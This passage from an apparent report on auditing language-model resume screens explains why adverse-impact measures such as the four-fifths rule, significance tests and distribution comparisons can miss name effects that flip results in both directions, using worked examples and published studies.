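The control is easy to add. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, includes swaps such as Keisha to Aaliyah, both typical names of Black women, and a re-run of 500 cases to measure noise.

There is also evidence that fragility doesn't explain everything. In a test outside hiring, *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared the effects of adding the word "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in a prompt. Averaged over five models, F1, a standard accuracy score, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". But an explicit racial label is a far stronger cue than a name, so we can't infer from this result how much of a name effect would remain in the same comparison.

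### Why a consistent lean is easier to pin on the name

A model's general sensitivity to small input changes can explain name effects in both directions, but it can't easily explain why the model keeps favouring the same group. Over thousands of resumes and many names per group, random changes should roughly cancel out, so any sizable gap that remains has to come from something the names in a group have in common. A consistent gap is therefore evidence about race or gender even without same-group name swaps. A balanced effect can't be distinguished from random changes without those swaps, so the finding about summaries needs this missing control more than most other findings in this field.

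Several experiments in which models judge applicants directly have found that the models favor some groups over others. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues) took the real applications of 801 people for teaching jobs in Texas, gave each application names and pronouns typical of eight groups, using 20 full names per group, and had eight models rate the results. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of equally qualified resumes, one a reworded copy of the other.

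*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) covers the newest models, testing 14 released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black first and last name and the other had a White first and last name.

| Experiment | What the model did | What the researchers compared | Result |
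|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated one applicant from 1 to 5 | Average rating of each group | Women and minority applicants moderately ahead |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Summarised one resume | Average tone, readability and similar measures | Some differences by race, almost none by gender |
| Rozado | Chose one of two CVs | Share of choices | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | Rated one CV from 1 to 10 | Average rating | Women ahead by a negligible amount |
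| Castleman and colleagues | Chose one of two equal resumes | Share of choices | White men chosen least, GPT-5 nearly even |
| Gao and colleagues | Said yes or no to one applicant | Pairs won by each group | Models since 2024 even or favouring Black names, by up to 3.0 points |

Rozado's experiment also includes a harmless edit, which replaced the names on the CVs with the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, 2.3 points from an even split, while gendered names shifted the choice by 6.9 points. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than either, as the models chose the first one 63.5% of the time.

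### Balanced changes behind an even result

Every comparison in the table lets gains and losses cancel, so none of them would detect a perfectly balanced name effect. Seshadri and colleagues used paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference between two versions of a summary is zero. If a woman's name made half the summaries warmer and the other half equally cooler, the test would not detect the effect. Their near-zero result for gender therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of instability in individual summaries.

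For race, a fifth of their statistical tests found some average difference between groups. They write that summaries differ meaningfully up to 20% of the time, and that in the worst case 20% of the candidates who reach this stage come across less favourably. But the test results don't show what share of applicants got a worse summary.

Gao and colleagues publish enough detail to separate the two directions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the White name gets a yes, and $c$ the number in which only the Black name does. Their test, McNemar's, uses the statistic

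$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

A large value means that, among the pairs with different results, one group is favored more often than chance would explain. If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the value is close to zero, whether the results differ in ten pairs or ten thousand.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that wrote summaries for Nghiem and colleagues, gave the Black and White names different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, about 15%. Black names received more yes answers, by 3.01 percentage points, or about 723 pairs. These figures imply that only the Black name got a yes in about 2,180 pairs and only the White name in about 1,460, so the reported gap is the difference between two larger counts.

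GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, is a more striking case. Gao and colleagues report no significant racial gap for it, only 0.14 percentage points, or about 34 pairs. Yet every model since 2024 gave different answers to the two resumes in at least 547 pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, that means at least 250 or so applicants got a yes only with a White name, and slightly more got one only with a Black name. A flip rate of at least 2.3% with almost no gap between groups is what two-directional instability looks like in yes-or-no decisions.

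We don't know how much of this the names caused. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models and treated each decision as deterministic, so they don't report a figure for re-run noise. A one-word answer probably varies less between runs than a sentence does, but GPT-4o-mini's summaries were unstable even with the randomness switched off. The researchers also don't report any swaps between two Black names or two White names.

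Castleman and colleagues tested for arbitrary choices in another way, by letting the models choose neither applicant. For equally qualified software engineers, GPT-5 declined to choose 98% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%, GPT-4o-mini 72%, and Llama 3.1 8B 18%. Unlike a group's share of the choices, this measure counts arbitrary choices in either direction. It suggests that the strongest models make far fewer of them than the small models that wrote the summaries. It can't isolate the effect of the name, though, because one resume in each pair was also reworded.

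### What could explain the conflicting directions

Most of these experiments found a preference for women and minority applicants, but the judges who read full summaries in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues favored no group. The simplest explanation is that those judges almost never saw the name. When GPT-4o-mini judged the resumes instead, it slightly favored Black names and women's names, which is much the same direction Gao and colleagues found for it. The one-directional and two-directional findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different steps in the process.

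The form of the question also matters. Rozado's models hardly distinguished men from women when they rated CVs one at a time, but clearly favoured women when they had to choose between two. A slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice between two about equally good CVs, but it may not change a score on a ten-point scale. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that when a model is forced to rank identical applications, its answer is arbitrary apart from a systematic effect of their order. Rozado's results don't support that claim, because women's names won more often even though each CV carried a man's name once and a woman's name once.

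The same work raises the possibility that a model responds differently to an obvious test than to a real application. A prompt with one profile under four names, one for each race, is an obvious test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* therefore includes a version in which the applicants also differ in quality, so that no single prompt looks like a test of bias. Experiments that show the model one applicant at a time are less exposed to this problem.

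The age of the models is a more popular explanation. According to Rozado, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models on resumes and found that they favoured White names and disadvantaged Black men. Castleman and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suspect that later training against bias has overcorrected. Gao and colleagues see a similar shift over time in their data. Their only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men's names by 1.92, and no later model significantly favoured either.

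That history is based on a single old model, and Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite bias in the same model family. GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher than men and White applicants, and it still did so when they reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly white school district. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also differed in nearly every other way. Gaebler and colleagues used detailed applications from real teachers and asked for a written assessment and a rating, while Gao and colleagues used short synthetic profiles for entry-level jobs and asked for one word. Training may well have changed the direction of bias over time, but the task seems able to change it too.

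Name effects also vary with the job. Rozado found that the preference for women was stronger in occupations that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48, although women were preferred in all 70 occupations. Castleman and colleagues found that the usual gaps shrank or reversed for a business development job that required German.

This suggests another way the balanced result for summaries could have arisen. Nghiem and colleagues pooled 232 job titles, and when they compared job families, they measured how much the wording varied with the name, not which group's names gained. If women's names gained in some jobs and lost in others, the pooled results would look balanced even though each job favored one gender's names. An employer filling only one of those jobs would then see a bias in one direction, which the four-fifths rule could detect if it were large enough.

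## What selection counts can show: the four-fifths ratio and its significance tests

The smallest bias the four-fifths rule can detect depends on how selective the employer is and how many of the name-dependent results favor the same group. A small table of counts is enough to calculate both.

### Passes under two names

Suppose an auditor runs the same $N$ resumes through a screen twice, first under names typical of group A and then under names typical of group B. Each resume falls into one of four cells: selected under both names, only under the group A name, only under the group B name, or under neither.

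| | Passes under the B name | Fails under the B name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the A name | $a$ | $b$ |
| Fails under the A name | $c$ | $d$ |

The A names have a selection rate of $(a+b)/N$ and the B names have one of $(a+c)/N$. When we subtract one from the other, the resumes that pass under both names cancel out:

$$\frac{a+b}{N}-\frac{a+c}{N}=\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

The flip rate is $f=(b+c)/N$. So the gap in selection rates depends on the difference between $b$ and $c$, while the number of resumes whose result changes with the name is their sum. (This assumes a screen with no re-run noise.)

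In a hypothetical set of 1,000 resumes, 450 pass under both names, 450 pass under neither, and 100 pass under only one. The table shows how the impact ratio changes as more of those 100 pass under the A name.

| Pass only under the A name | Pass only under the B name | Selection rate, A names | Selection rate, B names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0.96 |
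| 75 | 25 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |

The flip rate is 10% in every row, yet the ratio in the first row is a perfect 1.00. If these resumes belonged to 1,000 real people, half with A names and half with B names, about 50 of them would fail the screen but would have passed with a name from the other group. The totals look fair because about 25 of those 50 people would have A names and about 25 would have B names.

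In the last row, every flip hurts the B names, and the screen still satisfies the four-fifths rule.

We can therefore infer very little about the flip rate from a pair of selection rates. Rates of 55% and 45% are consistent with a flip rate of 10%, as in the last row, but also with a flip rate of 100%, where 550 resumes pass only under the A name and the other 450 pass only under the B name.

An employer's A and B applicants sent in different resumes, so its impact ratio, unlike the auditor's, combines any name effect with any difference in qualifications between the two groups. A group with stronger resumes can have a ratio of 1.00 despite a bias against its names, and weaker resumes alone can bring a group's ratio below 0.80.

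### The lowest ratio a flip rate can produce

For the auditor's matched resumes, we can work out how far a given flip rate could push the ratio. Suppose the A names do at least as well as the B names, and call their selection rate $s=(a+b)/N$. Then

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{a+c}{a+b}=1-\frac{b-c}{a+b}\;\ge\;1-\frac{b+c}{a+b}=1-\frac{f}{s}.$$

The inequality holds because $b-c$ can't be larger than $b+c$. The two are equal when $c$ is zero, so the ratio is at its lowest when every flip goes against the B names.

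The ratio can fall below 0.80 only if the flip rate $f$ is more than a fifth of $s$, the selection rate for the better-off names. With a flip rate of 10%, the ratio can't fall below 0.80 when $s$ is 50% or more, even if every flip goes the same way. If $s$ is 25%, the ratio could be as low as 0.60. If $s$ is 10%, it could be zero, with nobody selected under a B name.

The same arithmetic applies to the hiring simulation that Nghiem and colleagues ran. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemma's full summaries, the average flip rate was 4.4% at a passing score of 6, and the average score was about 7.0. Scores ran from 1 to 10, so failing applicants scored at most 5 and passing applicants at most 10, and at least 40% must have passed for the average to reach 7.0. If every flip hurt the same group, and that group's flip rate matched the average, the impact ratio would be at least $1-0.044/0.40$, or 0.89,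 which passes the four-fifths rule. To fail the rule, the group's flip rate would have to be nearly double the average.

The four-fifths rule flags a selective employer for a much smaller gap in hiring rates. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, though its gap is half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, though its gap is 17 points. They doubt that the first employer is obviously the greater threat to equal opportunity, which seems reasonable without knowing more about the jobs. A flip rate of 0.5% under name swaps would be enough to produce the first gap, but the second would require at least 17%.

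The verdict also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) explains that housing cases usually compare rejection rates, with 1.25 as the rule of thumb in place of 0.80. If a policy excludes 4% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of rejection rates is 4.0, well above 1.25, but the ratio of selection rates is 96/99, or 0.97, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it excludes 88% and 80%, the ratio of rejection rates is only 1.1, but the ratio of selection rates is 12/20, or 0.60, which fails. When $b$ and $c$ are equal, both ratios are 1, so switching ratios doesn't help detect a balanced name effect.

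### When one group's scores are more spread out

Unequal spread is different, because the four-fifths rule can detect it at some cutoffs. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same average, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1 for the A scores and 1.2 for the B scores. If the cutoff is $t$ points above the average, the impact ratio is the smaller of the two selection rates

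$$1-\Phi(t)\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Phi(t/1.2)$$

divided by the larger, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Cutoff | A applicants who pass | B applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the bottom 5% of As | 95.0% | 91.5% | 0.96 |
| At the median | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Passes the top 20% of As | 20.0% | 24.2% | 0.83 |
| Passes the top 10% of As | 10.0% | 14.3% | 0.70 |
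| Passes the top 5% of As | 5.0% | 8.5% | 0.59 |
| Passes the top 1% of As | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.38 |

The screen starts to fail the four-fifths rule when the cutoff is high enough that only about 17% of group A and 22% of group B pass. At that cutoff and above, group A is the disadvantaged group, although both groups have the same average score.

At cutoffs below the average, Bs pass less often than As, but the ratio never drops below about 0.95, so it always satisfies the four-fifths rule. In the first row, 8.5% of Bs fail compared with 5.0% of As, so a B applicant is 1.7 times as likely to fail, well above the ratio of 1.25 used in housing cases.

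If this pattern came from a name effect in which the B name moved the same resumes' scores further from the average, all the flips at any one cutoff would go the same way, because scores above the average would only rise and scores below it would only fall. The impact ratio would then equal its lowest possible value, $1-f/s$, at every cutoff. Selection counts can therefore reveal this kind of name effect, provided the cutoff isn't near the middle.

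An employer who wants to avoid trouble could set the cutoff near the middle of the ranking. Raghavan and Kim similarly warn that employers may choose a cutoff that equalises selection rates even though the underlying ranking favours one group. The groups will then fare differently at any later hiring step that uses the ranking.

Many employers use no cutoff. Some work down a ranked list and interview people until they make an offer, and some treat the software's output as one consideration among several. Raghavan and Kim also consider comparisons of selection rates ill-suited to software that writes free-form text about candidates. A recruiter who reads AI summaries makes no pass-or-fail decision until choosing whom to interview. The employer can count those decisions, but the counts combine the effect of the summary with everything else that influenced the recruiter.

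### Could the gap be chance?

The four-fifths rule by itself doesn't account for luck. In this report's first example, 60 of 100 As and 21 of 50 Bs passed, for a ratio of 0.70. A screen that gives both groups the same chance of passing could produce that result now and then, and several tests estimate how often.

The most common one divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

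$$z=\frac{p_A-p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the overall selection rate. In the example, the gap is 18 percentage points and the standard error is 8.6, so $z$ is 2.1. By convention, a gap of two standard errors or more counts as statistically significant, a rule lawyers usually call the "two standard deviations" test. If the groups had the same chance of passing, a gap of at least two standard errors in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty.

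The formula relies on an approximation that works badly with small numbers. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation. It keeps the total fixed at 81 passes among the 150 applicants, calculates the probability of each way those passes could be split between the 100 As and 50 Bs, and adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the one that occurred. The sum is 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so the gap is significant by one standard test but not by another.

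Fisher's test is known for being too cautious. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, review an adjustment that counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. They report that it tends to detect more real differences while keeping the false-alarm rate close to what the user intended. In the example, the adjustment lowers the p-value from 0.055 to about 0.047, making the gap significant again.

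A confidence interval is more informative than any of these verdicts, because it gives a range of impact ratios that fit the data. For a ratio $r=p_B/p_A$, a standard method calculates the range on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln r\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_A}{n_A\,p_A}+\frac{1-p_B}{n_B\,p_B}}.$$

For the example, this gives a range from 0.49 to 1.01. With only 150 applicants, we can't tell whether the B applicants had about half the A applicants' chance of passing or the same chance.

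According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, Morris and Lobsenz (2000) mainly proposed estimating the impact ratio and reporting an interval of this kind around it. The article adds that a test of the gap can only examine whether the true ratio is exactly 1, while an interval for the ratio can be compared with any value, including 0.80. It recommends the logarithmic method for samples of about 50 or fewer, and a similar calculation on the ratio itself for larger ones.

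The tests can be applied to the 1,000 resumes by treating the results under each name as if they came from 1,000 separate applicants, which is how they would look in an employer's records. The values of $z$ are then 0, 0.9, 2.2 and 4.5, from the top row of the table to the bottom. The last screen has an acceptable ratio of 0.82, but a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance. Such a gap can count as adverse impact under the Guidelines, so a significance test can detect a one-directional bias that the ratio alone would miss. It can also detect the bias in the third row, where three out of four flips hurt the B names.

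For the first row, $z$ is zero, and McNemar's test would find nothing either, since $b$ and $c$ are equal.

### How often the rule and the tests are wrong

With small groups, the four-fifths rule often gives false alarms. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have the same 50% chance of passing. Chance alone will put the impact ratio below 0.80 about 11% of the time. If the chance of passing is 10%, this will happen more than half the time, because only about ten people pass in each group, and a difference of two or three can push the ratio below 0.80.

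Adding groups makes this worse, because the rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. With eight groups of 100, one for each combination of race and gender in the summary experiment, at least one group's ratio would fall below 0.80 most of the time, even if every group had the same true selection rate of 50%.

Researchers began studying these errors soon after the rule appeared. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* presents a model for calculating the exact probabilities of a false alarm and of missing a real difference when the employer decides in advance how many people to select. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* summarises Greenberg's (1979) finding that strict use of the rule is likely to produce false alarms more than 5% of the time without making missed differences much rarer.

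The best-known simulation is by Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*. They drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations and put them through a hiring process with two hurdles. In pools of 200 applicants, 12% of them minority applicants, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time when the hurdles were demanding. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

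They then repeated the simulation with differences between groups like those in published research on hiring tests. The rule signalled adverse impact far more often, in about three-quarters of cases for a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview. So the rule does respond to the kind of gap it was written for, but a single employer with a ratio of 0.75 can't easily tell which simulation its case resembles.

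Significance tests reduce false alarms but miss some real differences. Raghavan and Kim illustrate the role of sample size with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. They rightly call the gap clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there $z$ is only 1.6, which is not statistically significant.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If applicants in two groups of 100 have true chances of passing of 50% and 40%, the true impact ratio is 0.80, but a standard two-sided test at the 5% level will detect the difference only about 29% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 390 applicants in each group.

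Morris and Lobsenz found that the test of the gap and the test of the ratio both had low power. They suggested accepting a higher rate of false alarms, or testing only for harm to the protected group, which lowers the threshold for significance. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and concluded that significance testing is of limited value in small samples because of low power. An employer that hires a few dozen people a year can't expect much help from any of these tests, whether its name effect runs in one direction or both.

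### Gaps too small to matter

Very large samples have the opposite problem. Raghavan and Kim note that with enough data, a test will probably find some statistically significant gap, because real hiring processes have small quirks that may not deserve legal action. Many analysts therefore ask separately whether a gap is practically significant, meaning large enough to care about.

In 2020 the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the part of the Labor Department that dealt with discrimination by federal contractors, published two scales for this. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes both.

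| Office's likely conclusion | Impact ratio | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Practical significance unlikely or very unlikely | 0.80 or more | 2 points or less |
| Likely | 0.70 to 0.80 | 2 to 5 points |
| Very likely | Below 0.70 | More than 5 points |

The office introduced the second scale mainly for selective employers, whose ratio can be low even when the process affects very few people. The scales can also disagree in the other direction. The screen with 100 flips against the B names falls in the top row by its ratio of 0.82 but in the bottom row by its gap of ten points. A balanced name effect falls in the top row on both scales, with a ratio of 1.00 and a gap of zero.

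These scales are now a better guide to how analysts think than to what the government will do. The law firm Seyfarth notes that Executive Order 11246, the basis for much of the office's work, is no longer in force. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective in January 2027. The National Law Review points out that this rule would not bind other agencies.

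Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, would rather have courts rely on measures that researchers use elsewhere. One is the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Another is the percentage of the variation in scores that group membership explains. Both use more information than a count of passes, and neither depends on the cutoff. But both are zero for a balanced name effect, because the groups have the same average. They are also zero when the groups' scores differ only in spread, a problem that the four-fifths ratio would detect on a screen with a high cutoff.

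### Why more applicants don't help

A larger employer can solve the problem of low power with more data if the bias runs mostly in one direction.

These tests can't distinguish a balanced effect from no effect. Each one starts from the same null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject, which is that both groups have the same chance of passing. When $b$ and $c$ balance, that assumption is true, so the test will reject it about 5% of the time, as it would for a screen that ignores names, whether there are a hundred applicants or a million.

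More data makes the screen look better because the confidence interval for the impact ratio narrows around 1. If both groups have selection rates of exactly 50%, the 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 1.09 with 1,000 applicants in each group and from 0.99 to 1.01 with 100,000. The employer correctly becomes more certain that the groups are selected at equal rates, but learns nothing about the one resume in ten that passes under one name and fails under the other.

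Name effects that flip results in both directions don't make selection rates vary more from month to month, so an employer couldn't notice them that way. If each applicant independently has a 50% chance of passing, the number who pass varies by the same amount whether names affect nobody's result or everybody's.

No real screen is perfectly balanced, and a large enough sample would reveal the imbalance. Suppose 10% of results flip and the flips split 52 to 48, roughly the largest imbalance that Nghiem and colleagues found in the wording of summaries. The gap in selection rates is then 0.4 percentage points. At selection rates near 50%, an employer would need about 125,000 applicants in each group for that gap to reach two standard errors. The impact ratio would be 0.99, which nobody would consider practically significant, and the employer would still not know that 10% of results flip.

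Splitting the data can reveal opposing name effects that collecting more data would not. For example, an employer might have two jobs with 1,000 resumes each. In the first job, 150 resumes pass under both names, 100 pass only under the A name and none pass only under the B name. In the second job, the A-only and B-only counts are reversed. When the jobs are pooled, both names have a selection rate of 20%, so the ratio is 1.00. Within each job, the selection rates are 25% and 15%, which gives a ratio of 0.60 and a $z$ of 5.6.

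An employer can divide its counts in the same way by office, seniority level or anything else it records. But each division leaves fewer applicants in each group, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the counts also works only if the direction of the flips is related to something the employer records. If the name raises one accountant's score and lowers another's because of incidental phrasing in their resumes, the flips will cancel out within every subgroup an employer would think to examine.

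### Passing the test by adding flips

Software developers run these tests before any employer uses the product. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which a developer compares the groups' selection rates, removes the data that contribute to a significant gap, rebuilds the model and repeats until it passes. They worry that developers will build models to pass the test without making them fairer.

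In the screen where 100 of 1,000 resumes pass only under the A name and none pass only under the B name, a developer could raise the ratio from 0.82 to 1.00 by eliminating those 100 flips. A change to the model that left them in place and created 100 new flips in favour of the B name would have the same effect on the ratio. Then 400 resumes would pass under both names, 400 under neither, and 100 under each name alone. Both selection rates would be 50%, so no test in this section would show a difference, even though the flip rate would have doubled to 20%.

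## What comparing whole score distributions between groups can show

A selection rate depends only on how many applicants' scores reached the cutoff. An auditor who has the scores can compare the groups' whole distributions and may find differences that don't show up at the employer's cutoff. Several tests can make this comparison, and some need far more applicants than others.

### What each test computes

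Let $F_A(x)$ be the share of group A that scores $x$ or lower. On a graph, this is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two groups' curves:

$$D=\max_x|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|.$$

If the cutoff is just above $x$, everyone who scores more than $x$ passes, so $D$ is also the largest gap in selection rates that any cutoff could produce. When there are more than two groups, *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) takes the largest gap between any two.

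The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps instead. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives it as the area between the two curves:

$$W=\int|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|\,dx.$$

With whole-number scores, this area is the sum of the absolute gaps in selection rates at every cutoff. Gaps in opposite directions therefore add up, whereas they cancel in the difference between the groups' averages. If the distance is zero, the selection rates are equal at every cutoff, a condition known as strong demographic parity. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) uses the distance to compare the outputs of income-prediction models for men and women.

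A quantile comparison is easier to explain to an employer. The 90th percentile of a group is the score that 90% of its members fall below, and the auditor subtracts one group's percentile from the other's:

$$\Delta(q)=Q_B(q)-Q_A(q).$$

Here $Q_A(q)$ is the score that a share $q$ of group A falls below. The average size of $\Delta(q)$ across all percentiles is again the Wasserstein distance.

Tests of spread ignore the averages. The simplest divides one group's variance, the square of its standard deviation, by the other's. It is reliable only if the scores follow a bell curve. The Brown–Forsythe test is less sensitive to the shape of the distribution. It replaces each score with its distance from the median of its own group, $z_{ij}=|x_{ij}-\tilde{x}_j|$, and then checks whether the average distance differs between groups:

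$$F=\frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar z_j-\bar z)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_j\sum_i(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2/(N-k)},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $n_j$ is the size of group $j$ and $N$ is the total number of applicants. A large $F$ means that the groups' average distances differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain.

### Same average, different spread

The two groups from the last section have bell curves with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The gap between their cumulative curves is largest at the scores about 1.09 points above and below the average. In group A, 13.7% are above the higher of these two scores, compared with 18.1% in group B, so $D$ is only 0.044.

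With $n$ applicants in each group, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level if the gap in the sample exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. A gap of 0.044 reaches that threshold with about 1,900 applicants per group. The test has more than 75% power at that size, because the largest gap in a sample tends to be bigger than the true one and can occur on either side of the average. Reaching 80% power takes fewer than 1,900 applicants per group, but still several times as many as a test of spread needs.

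| Comparison | Value in the example | Applicants per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between curves (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.044 | Somewhat fewer than 1,900 |
| Difference in 90th percentiles | 0.26 points | About 850 |
| Difference in the range from 10th to 90th percentile | 0.51 points | About 380 |
| Average distance from the median (Brown–Forsythe) | 0.80 and 0.96 points | About 270 |
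| Ratio of variances | 1.44 | About 240 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is poor at detecting differences in spread because it responds to any kind of difference between two distributions, and a difference in spread separates their cumulative curves only slightly at any one point. It is better at detecting that one group's scores are lower. If the averages differed by 0.2 points and the spreads were equal, the largest gap between the curves would be 0.08, which would reach the critical value with about 580 applicants per group.

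The Wasserstein distance in the example is 0.16 points. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because chance differences between samples make the distance positive even when the groups don't truly differ. With 100 applicants per group and no true difference, the distance would average about 0.18 points. An auditor can account for chance with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

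Another option is to train a classifier to guess people's group from the model's output, as in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The usual measure of its success, the AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The paper's classifier reached 0.71 for one pair of groups in an income dataset. In the example with unequal spread, the best possible classifier would reach only 0.56, barely above the paper's threshold of 0.55 for a violation.

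All these sample sizes are for a single test. If an auditor runs 100 tests and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, testing the ratio of variances takes about 560 applicants per group instead of 240.

### Do language models treat one group's resumes more erratically?

Few experiments on AI hiring have tested for unequal spread. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did, using 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction. The researchers removed the names and made three versions of each resume, one with "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with no gender label. Ten models scored each version from 0 to 10. The researchers then ranked the three versions of each resume and used permutation tests to compare the average and variance of the ranks.

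In permutation tests, seven of the ten models ranked the female versions significantly higher on average in at least one industry. The four-fifths rule flagged only four models, and the permutation tests also detected every case it flagged. Using the full ranking therefore detected one-directional bias in more models than using a ratio of counts.

None of the models showed a significant difference in variance (all p-values were above 0.08). Testing ranks could hide a difference, though. If the female label raised strong resumes and lowered weak ones, the female versions would rank first or last, but the male versions might do the reverse, making both sets of ranks equally variable. Tests on the scores themselves gave very similar results, so this is less of a concern. With only 100 resumes per industry, the tests could still have missed a modest difference.

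Wang and colleagues divide hiring bias into differences in average and differences in variance. Their scheme does not cover two-directional instability, because such instability changes neither.

### Why equal distributions can hide an unstable screen

The table compares two invented screens. Each scores the same three resumes under names typical of groups A, B and C.

| Resume | Stable screen: A | B | C | Unstable screen: A | B | C |
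|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The stable screen ignores names. In the unstable screen, every resume gets a 5 under one name, a 6 under another and a 7 under a third. With a cutoff of 6, two out of three name swaps change whether the resume passes. Yet under both screens, each group has one 5, one 6 and one 7. The groups therefore have equal averages, variances and percentiles, $D$ and the Wasserstein distance are zero, and a classifier could not predict group from score better than chance.

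Suppose thousands of people apply with resumes like these, each under one name, and the three kinds of resume are equally common in every group. Under either screen, an applicant from any group has a one-in-three chance of each score, so any given set of employer records is equally likely under both. Any calculation that uses only the scores and group labels will therefore flag both screens equally often, no matter how many people apply.

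This differs from the problem with unequal spread, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is merely inefficient and a large enough sample makes up for it.

Score distributions can be identical under A and B names even if the name changes every applicant's score. For example, suppose 1,000 applicants each have a different score under A names. Under B names, the lowest scorer could get the highest score while everyone else gets the next score down. The distribution would be unchanged, but 999 of the 1,000 applicants would do worse under a B name.

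Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what group data can reveal about the share of people that a change harms. His examples are website experiments and job training, but the mathematics also covers a screen if the auditor assigns names to resumes at random. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the selection rates under the two names, the share who would pass under the A name and fail under the B name lies between

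$$\max(0,\;p_A-p_B)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p_A,\;1-p_B).$$

With both rates at 50%, that share could be anywhere from zero to half of all applicants. Kallus proves that even infinite data cannot narrow this range without further information about them.

Knowing more about the resumes can lower the upper limit. Say an auditor can sort them into a strong 40% that pass 95% of the time under either name, a weak 40% that pass 5% of the time, and a middle 20% that pass half the time. Few strong resumes fail and few weak ones pass, so most of the possible harm is in the middle. Applying the formula to each tier gives an upper limit of 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.10, or 14% of all applicants, instead of 50%. The lower limit stays at zero, so an auditor could use this to show that a balanced name effect can't be very common, but not that one exists.

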